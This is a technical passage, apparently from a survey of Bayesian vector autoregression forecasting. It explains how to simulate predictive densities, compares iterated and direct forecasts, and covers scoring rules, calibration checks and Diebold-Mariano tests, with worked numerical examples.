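In the two-step forecast, $A_1$ multiplies itself, the intercept and next period's shock. At horizon $h$, the forecast involves $A_1^h$. For any fixed $\theta$ the density is still normal, but its mean and variance are nonlinear in $\theta$, and averaging over the posterior no longer gives a standard distribution. Researchers therefore approximate the integral by simulation.

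### Simulating future paths

The simulation uses the fact that a multi-step density is a chain of one-step densities, each conditional on the values before it. The algorithm is:

1. Draw a set of parameters from the posterior. With the conjugate prior, this means drawing $\Sigma$ from its inverse Wishart distribution and then $B$ from a normal distribution given $\Sigma$. For models without an explicit posterior, take a stored MCMC draw.
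2. If the model has stochastic volatility, draw next period's variances, starting from the same draw's estimate of current volatility.
3. Draw next period's shocks and compute $y_{t+1}$ from the VAR equation.
4. Treat the simulated $y_{t+1}$ as data, move one period ahead and repeat steps 2 and 3 up to horizon $H$.
5. Store the path, return to step 1 and repeat several thousand times.

In a model with constant coefficients, each simulated path must use the same set of coefficients throughout, because the coefficients are uncertain but do not change. A path with unusually high persistence next month should therefore also have it a year ahead. If the coefficients vary over time, their future paths must be simulated too. *Origins and Nature of Macroeconomic Instability in Vector Autoregressions* (2025) does this by drawing separate innovations for the common factors that move many coefficients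 together and for the movements specific to each coefficient.

The stored paths approximate the joint density of all variables at all horizons. Their average estimates the mean forecast, and the 5th and 95th percentiles give a 90% interval. To obtain the density for a few target variables, the researcher ignores the others. Sanchez-Martinez and Woźniak (2026), in *Forecasting with Bayesian Panel Vector Autoregressions Using the R Package bpvars*, use this method to report labour market forecasts from a model that also contains GDP, so the forecasts average over all the simulated paths of GDP. Similarly, a 20-variable VAR can supply a density for the three variables of a smaller competing model.

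Whole paths are also necessary for any quantity that combines several dates, such as cumulative growth over a year. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) instead forecasts changes in inflation, adds them up to obtain the future level, and sums the forecast error variances from steps 1 to $h$. This is correct only if the errors at different steps are independent, but an iterated model carries the same early shock into every later step. If changes follow an autoregression with coefficient 0.8 and shock variance 1, the variances sum to 7.0 four steps ahead, whereas the variance of the cumulated error is 18.9. The interval would be about 39% too narrow. With negatively autocorrelated changes, it would be too wide. Adding up the changes within each simulated path avoids the problem.

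### Simulating future volatility

Step 2 requires a law of motion for volatility, and this choice can matter as much as the estimate of current volatility. In the models that Chan reviews, log-variances usually follow a first-order autoregression and return gradually to a long-run average. Suppose a log-variance has a long-run average of 0, a current value of 1, an autoregressive coefficient of 0.9, and innovations with a standard deviation of 0.2. The shock variance is now 2.72, and its expected value four quarters ahead is 2.05. If the log-variance followed a random walk instead, the expected variance would rise to 2.94. Uncertainty about future volatility also fattens the tails of the predictive density, because the simulated shocks have low variance on some paths and high variance on others.

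The start of the COVID-19 pandemic exposed a weakness of these laws of motion. Standard stochastic volatility is persistent, so after a few extreme months a model can produce wide densities for many more months, as if a long turbulent period had begun. Chan describes an extension that gives each shock a small chance of having a standard deviation 2 to 20 times the normal one, for that period only. The model can then fit an extreme month as a temporary spike. The forecaster also draws these occasional outliers when simulating the future.

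Some models with a separate volatility process for each variable also give different densities when the variables are reordered. They build $\Sigma_t$ from a triangular matrix, which treats the first variable differently from the last. Chan cites a four-variable study by Jonas Arias, Juan Rubio-Ramírez and Minchul Shin in which reordering left the point forecasts essentially unchanged but could substantially alter the densities. The problem is likely to be worse in large VARs, which have far more possible orderings. Volatility with a single common factor does not depend on the order, and newer models avoid the triangular matrix.

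### Iterated and pseudo-iterated forecasts

A single series is enough to show how parameter uncertainty affects multi-step forecasts. Take the autoregression $y_t = \phi y_{t-1} + u_t$ with $\phi = 0.8$, shock variance 1 and current value 2. Four steps ahead, the mean is

$$0.8^4 \times 2 = 0.819,$$

and the variance from future shocks is

$$1 + 0.8^2 + 0.8^4 + 0.8^6 = 2.31.$$

Now suppose that $\phi$ is uncertain, with a normal posterior that has mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.05. Averaging $2\phi^4$ over draws of $\phi$ gives 0.838 instead of 0.819. The mean rises because $\phi^4$ is convex: a draw of 0.85 raises the forecast by 0.225, while a draw of 0.75 lowers it by only 0.186. For a general horizon, the gap is approximately

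$$\frac{h(h-1)}{2}\,\phi^{h-2}\,\mathrm{Var}(\phi)\,y_t,$$

which is zero one step ahead. The example also shows why each path must keep its coefficient. If the forecaster drew a new $\phi$ at every step, the mean would go back to 0.819.

| Horizon | Mean with $\phi$ fixed at 0.8 | Mean over draws of $\phi$ | Variance with $\phi$ fixed at 0.8 | Variance with uncertain $\phi$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
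| 1 | 1.600 | 1.600 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| 4 | 0.819 | 0.838 | 2.31 | 2.38 |
| 12 | 0.137 | 0.176 | 2.76 | 2.94 |

Carriero and colleagues call a forecast "iterated" if it averages over posterior draws in this way, and "pseudo-iterated" if it plugs the posterior mean of the coefficients into the VAR and runs it forward once. Litterman's published forecasts in the 1980s were pseudo-iterated because computing power was scarce, and Bańbura and colleagues used the same shortcut for their large VARs.

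For point forecasts, the shortcut loses almost no accuracy. In the 18-variable US model of Carriero and colleagues, the gains from full simulation were negligible. In their models for Canada, France and the United Kingdom, the root mean squared errors of the two methods always differed by less than 1%. The AR(1) example suggests why. Four steps ahead, the gap of 0.019 is tiny next to the forecast error's standard deviation of about 1.54, and ignoring it raises the expected squared error by less than 0.02%. González-Casasús and Schorfheide (2025), in *Misspecification-Robust Shrinkage and Selection for VAR Forecasts and IRFs*, also use the plug-in forecast, because the difference becomes negligible in large samples.

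Simulation noise can hide the gap. With 10,000 independent paths, the average of the simulated values of $y_{t+4}$ has a standard error of 0.015, almost as large as the gap. Averaging $2\phi^4$ across the draws and leaving out the future shocks reduces the standard error to 0.002. Carriero and colleagues compute their iterated point forecasts this way. Percentile estimates must include the shocks and are noisier, with a standard error of about 0.033 for the 5th percentile. MCMC draws are usually correlated, so they give less precision than the same number of independent draws.

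Adding shocks to a pseudo-iterated forecast gives a plug-in density, which leaves out coefficient uncertainty. In the example, where the current value is 2, this makes the four-step standard deviation only 1.5% too small. The omission matters more when the series is far from its average. With a current value of 10, the standard deviation is 1.85 if coefficient uncertainty is included, but the plug-in value is still 1.52. Plug-in densities are therefore most likely to be too narrow after a large shock, such as a deep recession.

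Full simulation is also practical with the conjugate prior, because the symmetry that speeds up estimation also speeds up drawing the coefficients. For the 18-variable model of Carriero and colleagues, the symmetry cuts the number of operations in the main matrix calculation by a factor of about 5,800.

### Direct forecasts

A direct forecast avoids iteration by estimating a separate regression for each horizon:

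$$y_{t+h} = c_h + A_{1,h}\,y_t + \dots + A_{p,h}\,y_{t-p+1} + v_{t+h}.$$

A 12-month forecast then comes from regressing each month's values on data from at least 12 months earlier. Because the forecast is linear in the coefficients, the Student-t formula is available at every horizon. However, the formula assumes that the errors $v$ are uncorrelated over time, which is false beyond one step. If the AR(1) model above is true, the four-step error is

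$$v_{t+4} = u_{t+4} + 0.8u_{t+3} + 0.64u_{t+2} + 0.512u_{t+1}.$$

Successive errors share three of their four shocks and have a correlation of 0.71. The closed-form density does not account for this correlation, so it overstates how informative the data are about the coefficients.

*Evaluating the Accuracy of Forecasts from Vector Autoregressions* (Clark and McCracken, 2013) shows that iterated and direct forecasts converge as the sample grows if the VAR is correctly specified. In a finite sample, the direct coefficients are noisier. For the AR(1) example, the large-sample variance of the direct estimate of $\phi^4$ is 62% higher than that of the iterated estimate. *Variable Selection and Inference for Multi-period Forecasting Problems* (Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann, 2009) finds that iteration has the largest advantage when the sample is short or the horizon is long.

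Misspecification can reverse the ranking. Suppose a series follows

$$y_t = 0.5y_{t-1} + 0.3y_{t-2} + u_t,$$

but the forecaster includes only one lag. In a large sample, the estimated one-step coefficient is 0.714, and iterating it four times gives 0.260. The best coefficient for predicting $y_{t+4}$ from $y_t$ alone is 0.469, which is the value a direct regression estimates. The iterated forecast returns to the average much too quickly, and its mean squared error is 5.6% higher. Including the second lag would remove the bias at its source. A VAR with 12 or 13 lags therefore probably has less to gain from direct forecasts than one with two.

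The choice between direct and iterated forecasts depends on whether the bias from iterating a misspecified model exceeds the extra noise in the direct coefficients. González-Casasús and Schorfheide propose a criterion that estimates the forecast risk from bias and noise together, and use it to choose the method, the amount of shrinkage and the number of lags separately for each horizon. In their simulations, this approach did only slightly worse than a conventional iterated Bayesian VAR when the VAR was correctly specified, and substantially better when it was misspecified. They also found that choosing the shrinkage and lags well often narrowed the difference between direct and iterated forecasts, so results from comparing the two with least squares may not hold for Bayesian VARs.

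Carriero and colleagues compared the two methods on their US data. They used growth rates because separate regressions for the levels at different horizons do not readily give a density for the growth between those horizons. At horizons below six months, direct forecasts were worse on average by less than 1% in root mean squared error and by less than 1 in the score (log points times 100). At longer horizons, they were worse on average by 2.3% in root mean squared error and by 6.4 in the score, which means that the direct model typically assigned about 6% less density to the outcome. The long-horizon differences were sizable for some variables, including payrolls, retail sales and housing starts. The invalid assumption about the errors may explain part of the loss in the score.

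Older evidence supports this. Pesaran and colleagues reanalysed 170 US series from a well-known comparison by Massimiliano Marcellino, James Stock and Mark Watson, and confirmed that iterated forecasts were the best overall among models that predict each series from its own past.

In *Bayesian Dynamic Factor Models for High-Dimensional Matrix-Valued Time Series* (2024), a direct one-year forecast of US growth after the 2008–09 recession jumped to about 5% in early 2010, well ahead of the actual recovery. An iterated forecast followed the slow recovery more closely, but the two forecasts came from different factor models, so iteration may not explain all of the difference.

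The choice between iterated and direct forecasts can also affect comparisons of model size. When Carriero and colleagues switched to direct forecasts, the average advantage of their 18-variable model over a seven-variable one shrank, and at longer horizons the smaller model became slightly more accurate for many variables. They suggest that the seven-variable VAR is somewhat misspecified because it omits relevant variables, and that direct forecasts are less affected by this misspecification. If so, part of the larger model's advantage in iterated forecasts comes from errors that build up as the smaller model is iterated.

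### Correlated shocks

A predictive density also depends on the correlations between shocks, even for a single variable. Suppose that $y_1$ depends on the previous values of $y_1$ and $y_2$, each with a coefficient of 0.5, and that both variables have shocks with variance 1 and correlation 0.8. The two-step variance of $y_1$ is then 1.9. A model that assumes uncorrelated shocks would give 1.5, because it ignores that next period's two shocks tend to push $y_1$ in the same direction.

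Carriero and colleagues tested this assumption by fixing a diagonal $\Sigma$, as Litterman did, while shrinking own lags and other variables' lags equally. On average, the root mean squared error was 10.6% higher than their baseline's and the score was 24.9 lower. The diagonal model's point forecasts were worse for every combination of variable and horizon, and its densities were worse for 97% of them. Shrinking other variables' lags more strongly reduced the average losses to 0.9% and 1.4.

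The loss in point accuracy is puzzling, however. The formula for $\bar{B}$ under the conjugate prior does not contain $\Sigma$, so making $\Sigma$ diagonal should not by itself change the posterior mean of the coefficients, and the pseudo-iterated results suggest that point forecasts depend on little else. The cause may instead be that Litterman's original prior lacked the two additions that favour persistent behaviour. Removing these from the levels model raised its errors by a similar amount. The effect on densities is easier to attribute to the covariance matrix, because average log scores improved when Carriero and colleagues kept the diagonal matrix for drawing the coefficients but allowed correlations when drawing the shocks.

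## Scoring point forecasts and predictive densities

The evaluation loop produces a point forecast and a predictive density for every variable, horizon and forecast origin. Researchers then give each forecast a numerical score based on the outcome and rank the models by their average scores. Early work on large VARs mostly scored point forecasts. Koop (2010), in *Forecasting with Medium and Large Bayesian VARs*, used a US dataset of 168 quarterly series and concluded that evaluations should also use measures based on the whole predictive density.

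### Squared errors

Let $\hat y_{i,t+h}$ be the forecast of variable $i$ made at origin $t$ for $h$ periods ahead. With $P$ such forecasts, the mean squared forecast error is

$$\mathrm{MSFE}_{i,h} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_t \left(\hat y_{i,t+h} - y_{i,t+h}\right)^2.$$

The mean of the predictive density is the forecast that minimises the expected squared error. The MSFE is in squared units, so many studies report its square root (RMSFE), which is in the units of the variable. *Origins and Nature of Macroeconomic Instability in Vector Autoregressions* scores a four-variable US VAR with drifting coefficients and stochastic volatility from 1980 to 2013. With two lags, its RMSFE for the federal funds rate rises from 0.38 percentage points one quarter ahead to 2.44 eight quarters ahead. For GDP growth, the RMSFE stays between 0.62 and 0.72.

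To compare accuracy across variables, researchers divide a model's MSFE by that of a benchmark. A relative MSFE below 1 means the model is more accurate than the benchmark. Some studies, including one by Carriero and colleagues, use the ratio of RMSFEs instead. A 10% reduction in RMSFE is equivalent to a 19% reduction in MSFE.

A relative measure also depends on how good the benchmark is. The same four-variable study proposes a version in which a few common factors drive the coefficients. With five lags and separate factors for each group of parameters, this version lowers the RMSFE for GDP growth eight quarters ahead by 23% relative to the standard model with five lags. But that benchmark is poor, with an RMSFE of 0.92. The 23% reduction brings the RMSFE to about 0.71, which is still higher than the 0.67 of the standard model with two lags.

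### The log score and the CRPS

The log score is the logarithm of the predictive density at the outcome:

$$\mathrm{LS}_{t,h} = \log p(y_{t+h} \mid Y_t).$$

A difference of 0.1 log points between two models means that one gave the outcome about 10% more density. The level of a log score has no such meaning, because it depends on the units of measurement. Multiplying quarterly inflation by four to annualise it lowers every model's log score by $\log 4$, or 1.39, and leaves the differences between models unchanged.

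The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) uses the cumulative distribution function $F$, which gives the forecast probability of an outcome at or below each value $z$:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \left(F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{z \ge y\}\right)^2 dz = E|X - y| - \tfrac{1}{2}E|X - X'|.$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{z \ge y\}$ is 1 if $z$ is at least as large as the outcome and 0 otherwise, and $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the predictive density. The CRPS has the same units as the variable. For a point forecast it reduces to the absolute error, so it can compare point forecasts with densities. For a normal density with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, it equals

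$$\sigma\left[w\,(2\Phi(w) - 1) + 2\varphi(w) - \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}}\right], \qquad w = \frac{y - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the standard normal density and distribution function.

Papers differ on whether higher or lower scores are better. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines all scores so that higher is better, while most of the more recent literature does the opposite, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025). VAR studies usually mix the two conventions, treating higher log scores and lower CRPS values as better.

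### Proper scores

A score is proper if forecasters can expect to do best by reporting the distribution they actually believe in. Write $S(F, y)$ for a score where higher is better, and suppose that outcomes come from a distribution $G$. The score is proper if

$$E_{y \sim G}\,S(G, y) \ \ge\ E_{y \sim G}\,S(F, y) \quad \text{for all } F \text{ and } G,$$

and strictly proper if equality holds only for $F = G$. The log score and the CRPS are both strictly proper for the densities that VARs normally produce. If $f$ and $g$ are the densities of $F$ and $G$, the expected loss from reporting $F$ instead of $G$ is

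$$\int g(z)\log\frac{g(z)}{f(z)}\,dz \ \text{ for the log score,} \qquad \int (F(z) - G(z))^2\,dz \ \text{ for the CRPS.}$$

Neither expression can be negative. The squared error of the mean forecast is proper but not strictly proper, since every distribution with the right mean has the same expected score.

Scores that look sensible can fail this test. One is the predictive density at the outcome, without the logarithm. Suppose outcomes are standard normal. Reporting that distribution gives an expected score of 0.28, but reporting a uniform distribution between −0.5 and 0.5 gives 0.38, even though 62% of outcomes fall outside that range. Another is the squared error plus the forecast variance, where lower is better. A forecaster can always improve this score by reporting a variance of zero.

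Gneiting and Raftery point out that skill scores, which measure a forecast's score relative to a reference forecast's, are generally improper even if the underlying score is proper. The percentage gains in CRPS that many VAR studies report are skill scores. For one such measure, the benefit of misreporting becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows, so the problem is probably small with a hundred or more forecasts.

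The log score and the CRPS are both proper, but they treat near misses differently. The log score is local, so it depends only on the density at the outcome itself. José-Miguel Bernardo showed in 1979 that, under regularity conditions, it is essentially the only proper score with this property. The CRPS also rewards probability placed close to the outcome. Krüger, Lerch and colleagues (2016), in *Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output*, consider the choice between these features ultimately subjective.

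### A sharp forecast and a wide one

Suppose two models forecast quarterly inflation with normal densities centred on 2, one with a standard deviation of 0.5 and the other with a standard deviation of 1. Their squared errors are identical whatever inflation turns out to be, so the MSFE cannot distinguish between them.

| Outcome | Log score, s.d. 0.5 | Log score, s.d. 1 | CRPS, s.d. 0.5 | CRPS, s.d. 1 |
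|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | −0.73 | −1.04 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 4 | −8.23 | −2.92 | 1.72 | 1.45 |
| 6 | −32.23 | −8.92 | 3.72 | 3.44 |

When the outcome is 2.5, the sharper forecast gains about 0.32 log points. When the outcome is 4, it loses about 5.3, which offsets its gains from about 17 ordinary quarters. On the CRPS, it gains 0.030 at 2.5 and loses 0.265 at 4, which offsets its gains from about nine ordinary quarters.

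The two scores diverge further as outcomes become more extreme. At a distance $d$ from the mean, the sharper forecast's advantage in log score is $0.69 - 1.5d^2$, which falls without limit. Its CRPS disadvantage never exceeds 0.28, because both forecasts' CRPS values eventually grow one for one with the distance. At an outcome of 6, the sharper forecast loses 73 quarters' worth of gains on the log score but only about nine on the CRPS.

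For this reason, *Origins and Nature of Macroeconomic Instability in Vector Autoregressions* prefers the CRPS. Yet the large loss in log score is informative, because an outcome of 4 or more has a probability of 2.3% under the wider forecast and 0.003% under the sharper one. A single such quarter is strong evidence that the sharper density is too narrow. The log score suits users who care about the probability of rare events, but one or two quarters, such as those at the start of the pandemic, can determine the ranking.

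A plot of cumulative scores shows whether this has happened. It adds up the difference in log scores between two models from the first forecast to each later date. In the example, the line rises by 0.32 per ordinary quarter and drops by 5.3 whenever the outcome is 4. Over 40 quarters with one such outcome, the sharper forecast finishes 7.1 log points ahead, but with three it finishes 4.1 behind. Two pairs of models can have the same average difference even if one pair's line rises steadily and the other's rises in a single jump. *Dynamic Factor Stochastic Volatility-in-Mean VAR for Large Macroeconomic Panels*, for example, finds that its preferred model beats the benchmark for more variables during major disruptions such as the 2008 financial crisis, which an average over the whole evaluation sample would not show.

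### Cumulative log scores and the marginal likelihood

When the plot covers one-step joint log scores for all variables in the VAR, its height has a further interpretation. The one-step predictive density averages over the posterior from the previous period, which by Bayes' rule is

$$p(\theta \mid Y_{s-1}) = \frac{p(Y_{s-1} \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(Y_{s-1})}.$$

Substituting this into the predictive density gives

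$$p(y_s \mid Y_{s-1}) = \int p(y_s \mid Y_{s-1}, \theta)\,p(\theta \mid Y_{s-1})\,d\theta = \frac{\int p(Y_s \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta}{p(Y_{s-1})} = \frac{p(Y_s)}{p(Y_{s-1})}.$$

Each log one-step-ahead predictive density is a difference, $\log p(Y_s) - \log p(Y_{s-1})$. If we treat the initial lags as given and sum these differences over the whole sample, every term cancels except $\log p(Y_T)$, the log marginal likelihood.

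A sum that starts after a training period of $R$ observations is

$$\sum_{s=R+1}^{T} \log p(y_s \mid Y_{s-1}) = \log p(Y_T) - \log p(Y_R).$$

The sum of a model's one-step-ahead log predictive likelihoods is the log density of the data after date $R$, with the posterior at $R$ serving as the prior. The difference between two models' sums is the log of a Bayes factor, the ratio of the densities they assign to those data. If one model's sum is 2.3 higher, the data are about ten times as likely under that model.

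Leaving out the first $R$ scores removes much of the prior's influence. Suppose a series fluctuates around an unknown mean with shocks of variance 1, and the prior for the mean is normal, centred on 0. If the data stay near 0, raising the prior standard deviation from 10 to 100 lowers the log marginal likelihood by 2.3. Almost all of this loss comes from the first observation, which is predicted from the prior alone. The observations after the 40th account for only about 0.0001 of it. The prior's influence fades more slowly in a large VAR, because the training sample may have fewer observations than each equation has coefficients.

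The identity requires exact predictive densities, an expanding window, re-estimation every period and an unchanged prior. It fails with a rolling window or when $\lambda$ is chosen again at each origin. It also fails for a single variable from a larger VAR, because the sum leaves out the densities of the other variables.

A different problem keeps the exponential of a sum of multi-step scores from being a Bayes factor. The two-step score for date $t+2$ is $\log p(y_{t+2} \mid Y_t)$, which does not condition on $y_{t+1}$, so multiplying such densities across dates does not give the joint density of the data. In a persistent series, one large shock also enters several forecast errors, and a sum of four-quarter scores can count it four times.

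### Computing scores from simulation draws

When the predictive density has no formula, the researcher must estimate its value at the outcome from the simulated draws. There are three common methods.

The simplest fits a normal density to the draws. If $\bar y$ and $V$ are their mean and variance, the estimated log score is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log(2\pi) + \log V + \frac{(y_{t+h} - \bar y)^2}{V}\right].$$

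Carriero and colleagues used this approximation throughout their 2012 study. It captures only the mean and variance of the predictive density. Suppose half the parameter draws imply a normal density with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5, and the other half imply one with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. The true predictive density is the average of the two, which has a taller peak and fatter tails than the approximation, a normal density with mean 2 and variance 0.625.

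| Outcome | True log score | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.51 | −0.68 |
| 3.25 | −2.22 | −1.93 |
| 6 | −9.61 | −13.48 |

The approximation is too low in the centre, too high at moderate distances and far too low in the tails. In a crisis, this lowers the scores of models with stochastic volatility, because the approximation omits their fat tails. Krüger and colleagues show that the approximate log score is still a proper score for the original density, though not a strictly proper one. They suggest that using it may therefore not be too much of a problem in practice.

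A kernel estimate instead places a small bump on each draw and adds up the bumps. It can reproduce any shape, but smoothing flattens the peak slightly, and the estimate is less reliable in the tails, where there are few draws. With 10,000 draws from a standard normal density, the usual rule for a normal kernel gives a width of 0.17. At an outcome of 0, the estimated log score is only about 0.01 too low on average. At an outcome of 5, the true log score is −13.4, but the kernel estimate is about −32 if the largest draw is 3.85, a typical value.

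The third method averages the conditional densities over the parameter draws:

$$\hat p(y_{t+h} \mid Y_t) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} p(y_{t+h} \mid Y_t, \theta_i).$$

In a VAR with normal shocks, each term is a normal density given the parameters and any future volatilities. The researcher can also simulate each path up to $h-1$ and average the one-step densities for the last period. The estimated density is unbiased, but its logarithm is slightly too low on average because the logarithm is concave. In the example above, with 5,000 independent draws and an outcome of 6, this bias is about 0.0001. It can be larger when a few draws account for most of the density, which is more likely for joint scores of many variables.

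In simulations with a fat-tailed predictive density, Krüger and colleagues found that averaging conditional densities over 50 draws gave a better approximation under the log score than a kernel density estimate from 20,000 draws. They also forecast US GDP growth over 74 quarters with an autoregression whose shock variance switches between two states, and repeated the estimation with 16 random seeds. Averaging the conditional densities gave the most stable scores. With few draws, the kernel scores varied substantially between seeds, enough to make similar models hard to compare.

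The CRPS can be computed from predictive draws, without a density. The researcher replaces $E|X - y|$ with the average distance between the draws and the outcome, and $E|X - X'|$ with the average distance between all pairs of draws. As the number of draws grows, the result converges to the true CRPS for any predictive density with a finite mean. *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts with scoringRules* (2017) describes an R package that computes the same value from the sorted draws, which is much faster than comparing every pair.

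### Calibration

Scores rank models, but the best-scoring model can still have predictive densities that are much too wide or too narrow. Geweke and Amisano (2010), in *Comparing and evaluating Bayesian predictive distributions of asset returns*, therefore compare five models of daily stock returns by their predictive likelihoods and also evaluate each model on its own with probability integral transforms.

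The probability integral transform (PIT) is the predictive distribution function evaluated at the outcome, $F_t(y_{t+h})$. With simulation output, it is the share of draws below the outcome. If the predictive densities are correct, the PITs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and one-step PITs are also independent over time. In a histogram of the PITs, densities that are too narrow produce too many values near 0 and 1, and densities that are too wide produce a hump in the middle. If outcomes have a standard deviation of 1 and the model assumes 0.5, about 41% of the PITs lie below 0.05 or above 0.95, instead of 10%.

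Interval coverage is a simpler check. A 68% interval should contain 68% of outcomes, and a higher share means the intervals are too wide. *Origins and Nature of Macroeconomic Instability in Vector Autoregressions* (December 2025 version) reports the coverage of 68% intervals eight quarters ahead. The results below are for its standard model, in which every coefficient follows its own random walk.

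| Variable | Coverage, 2 lags | Average length, 2 lags | Coverage, 5 lags | Average length, 5 lags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 0.82 | 1.65 | 0.99 | 5.54 |
| Inflation | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 1.99 |
| Federal funds rate | 0.70 | 4.75 | 0.81 | 7.51 |
| Credit spread | 0.69 | 1.59 | 0.92 | 2.69 |

With five lags, the intervals for GDP growth contain nearly every outcome. A 68% interval from a normal density is about two standard deviations long, so a length of 5.54 implies a standard deviation of about 2.8, while the model's RMSFE is only 0.92. A likely cause is the number of drifting coefficients, which rises from 36 to 84. Their future movements are uncertain, and iterating the forecast compounds this uncertainty.

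The CRPS reflects much of the problem. Going from two lags to five raises the RMSFE for GDP growth by 37% but almost doubles the CRPS, from 0.38 to 0.74. The versions with common factors lower the five-lag CRPS by 20% to 22%, but their 68% intervals still contain 96% or 97% of outcomes. A model can therefore improve greatly on a relative score and still be badly calibrated.

Correct average coverage can also hide offsetting errors. Suppose the standard deviation of outcomes is 0.5 in half the quarters and 1 in the others, and a constant-variance model uses the average variance throughout. Its 68% intervals contain 73% of outcomes overall, but 88% in calm quarters and only 57% in turbulent ones. Peter Christoffersen's tests therefore check both coverage and whether hits and misses cluster over time. For forecasts $h$ periods ahead, some clustering among forecasts up to $h-1$ periods apart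 is normal because they share shocks.

The four-variable study also reports these tests, but their results are hard to reconcile with its coverage rates, which are the safer guide. For GDP growth one quarter ahead with two lags, the coverage test rejects the model at the 1% level even though coverage is 0.68, exactly the nominal rate.

Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. A model that always predicts the historical distribution of inflation may be well calibrated even though it uses no current information. Among calibrated forecasts, the sharper ones are better, and proper scores such as the CRPS reward both calibration and sharpness.

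### Scoring several variables together

Policymakers often care about joint outcomes, such as low growth combined with high inflation. The joint log score evaluates forecasts of such outcomes directly, but scores for different sets of variables are not comparable. Berg (2015), in *Multivariate Forecasting with BVARs and DSGE Models*, computed joint log scores for up to 15 euro area variables, using a multivariate normal approximation because kernel estimates are not feasible in so many dimensions. Four quarters ahead, VARs estimated by least squares had higher joint log scores than Bayesian VARs of the same size, even though their point forecasts were less accurate.

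For joint point accuracy, Berg uses the matrix of mean squared errors and cross-products,

$$\Omega_h = \frac{1}{P}\sum_t e_{t+h}\,e_{t+h}',$$

where $e_{t+h}$ holds the forecast errors for all target variables. The trace of $\Omega_h$ is the sum of the individual MSFEs, so each variable must first be scaled, for example by its standard deviation. The log determinant needs no scaling to rank models, because changing the units shifts it by the same amount for every model. It also takes account of correlations. If two variables each have an MSFE of 1, the trace is 2 whatever the correlation between their errors. The log determinant is 0 if the errors are uncorrelated and −1.02 if their correlation is 0.8. The lower value reflects more accurate forecasts of the difference between the two variables, even though forecasts of their sum are less accurate.

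The trace and the log determinant can rank models of different sizes differently. In Berg's one-quarter forecasts of 15 variables, a 23-variable Bayesian VAR had a lower trace than a 15-variable one (10.33 against 11.73) but a higher log determinant (−18.52 against −19.31). The larger model was more accurate on average across the variables, but less accurate when comovement was included.

The energy score extends the CRPS to several variables. In its usual form, with lower values better, it is

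$$\mathrm{ES}(F, y) = E\lVert X - y\rVert - \tfrac{1}{2}E\lVert X - X'\rVert,$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are now independent draws of the whole vector and $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the ordinary Euclidean distance. Gneiting and Raftery show that it is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean distance from the origin. Researchers can compute it from simulated vectors without estimating a density, but they should standardise the variables first, since otherwise the most volatile series dominates the distances. Krüger and colleagues note that forecasters have not agreed on a preferred multivariate score.

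## Testing whether one model forecasts better than another

One of two models will almost always have a better average score, even when both are equally good. To judge whether the difference in average scores could be due to chance, researchers compare it with how much such differences normally vary. Most use a test that Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed in 1995, or one derived from it.

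### The Diebold-Mariano test

The test treats the difference between two models' losses as a single time series and checks whether its mean is zero. For $P$ forecasts at horizon $h$, the steps are:

1. For each forecast, compute $d_t = L_{1,t} - L_{2,t}$, where $L$ is the loss, such as the squared error. Positive values favour model 2.
2. Average the differences to get $\bar d$.
3. Estimate their long-run variance, $\hat\omega^2 = \hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{j=1}^{h-1}\hat\gamma_j$, where $\hat\gamma_j$ is the sample covariance between differences $j$ periods apart.
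4. Compute $t = \bar d\,/\sqrt{\hat\omega^2/P}$ and compare it with the standard normal distribution.

Suppose 100 one-step forecasts give a mean difference of 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.6. The standard error is 0.06 and $t$ is 1.67. This exceeds the 5% critical value for a one-sided test (1.64) but not for a two-sided test (1.96).

Successive multi-step forecast errors share shocks, so their loss differences tend to be correlated. For four-quarter forecasts, autocorrelations of 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 at the first three lags would double the long-run variance. The standard error then rises to 0.085 and $t$ falls to 1.18, so the same average lead is not significant in either test.

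With few forecasts, the estimated long-run variance is often too low and the test rejects too often. David Harvey, Stephen Leybourne and Paul Newbold therefore proposed multiplying $t$ by

$$\sqrt{\frac{P + 1 - 2h + h(h-1)/P}{P}}$$

and taking critical values from a Student-t distribution with $P-1$ degrees of freedom. With 100 four-step forecasts the factor is 0.965, which lowers $t$ from 1.18 to 1.14. With 40 twelve-step forecasts it is 0.71.

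Gianni Amisano and Raffaella Giacomini extended the test to predictive densities in 2007. Their $d_t$ is the log score of model 2 minus that of model 1, and the $t$-ratio is otherwise the same. They also allow weights that emphasise part of the distribution, such as the tails. But weighting log scores by where the outcome falls makes the score improper, because a model can raise its score by moving probability into the region with more weight.

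### Equal accuracy with true or estimated coefficients

*Advances in Forecast Evaluation* (Clark and McCracken, 2011) distinguishes two kinds of equal predictive ability. Two models have equal predictive ability at the population level if they are equally accurate with their true coefficients, and in the finite sample if they are equally accurate with estimated ones.

Suppose a series fluctuates around a mean $\mu$ with shocks of variance 1. Model 1 always forecasts zero, and model 2 forecasts the average of the last 25 observations. The table gives their expected squared errors.

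| True mean | Model 1 | Model 2, true mean known | Model 2, mean estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| 0.1 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| 0.2 | 1.04 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| 0.3 | 1.09 | 1.00 | 1.04 |

If the true mean is known, the models forecast equally well only at $\mu = 0$. With an estimated mean, they do so at $\mu = 0.2$, where the bias from ignoring the mean equals the noise from estimating it. At $\mu = 0.1$, a population-level test with enough data will reject in favour of model 2, although model 1 gives better forecasts. Rejection therefore shows that the extra coefficients are not all zero, but a forecaster with a limited sample may still forecast better without estimating them.

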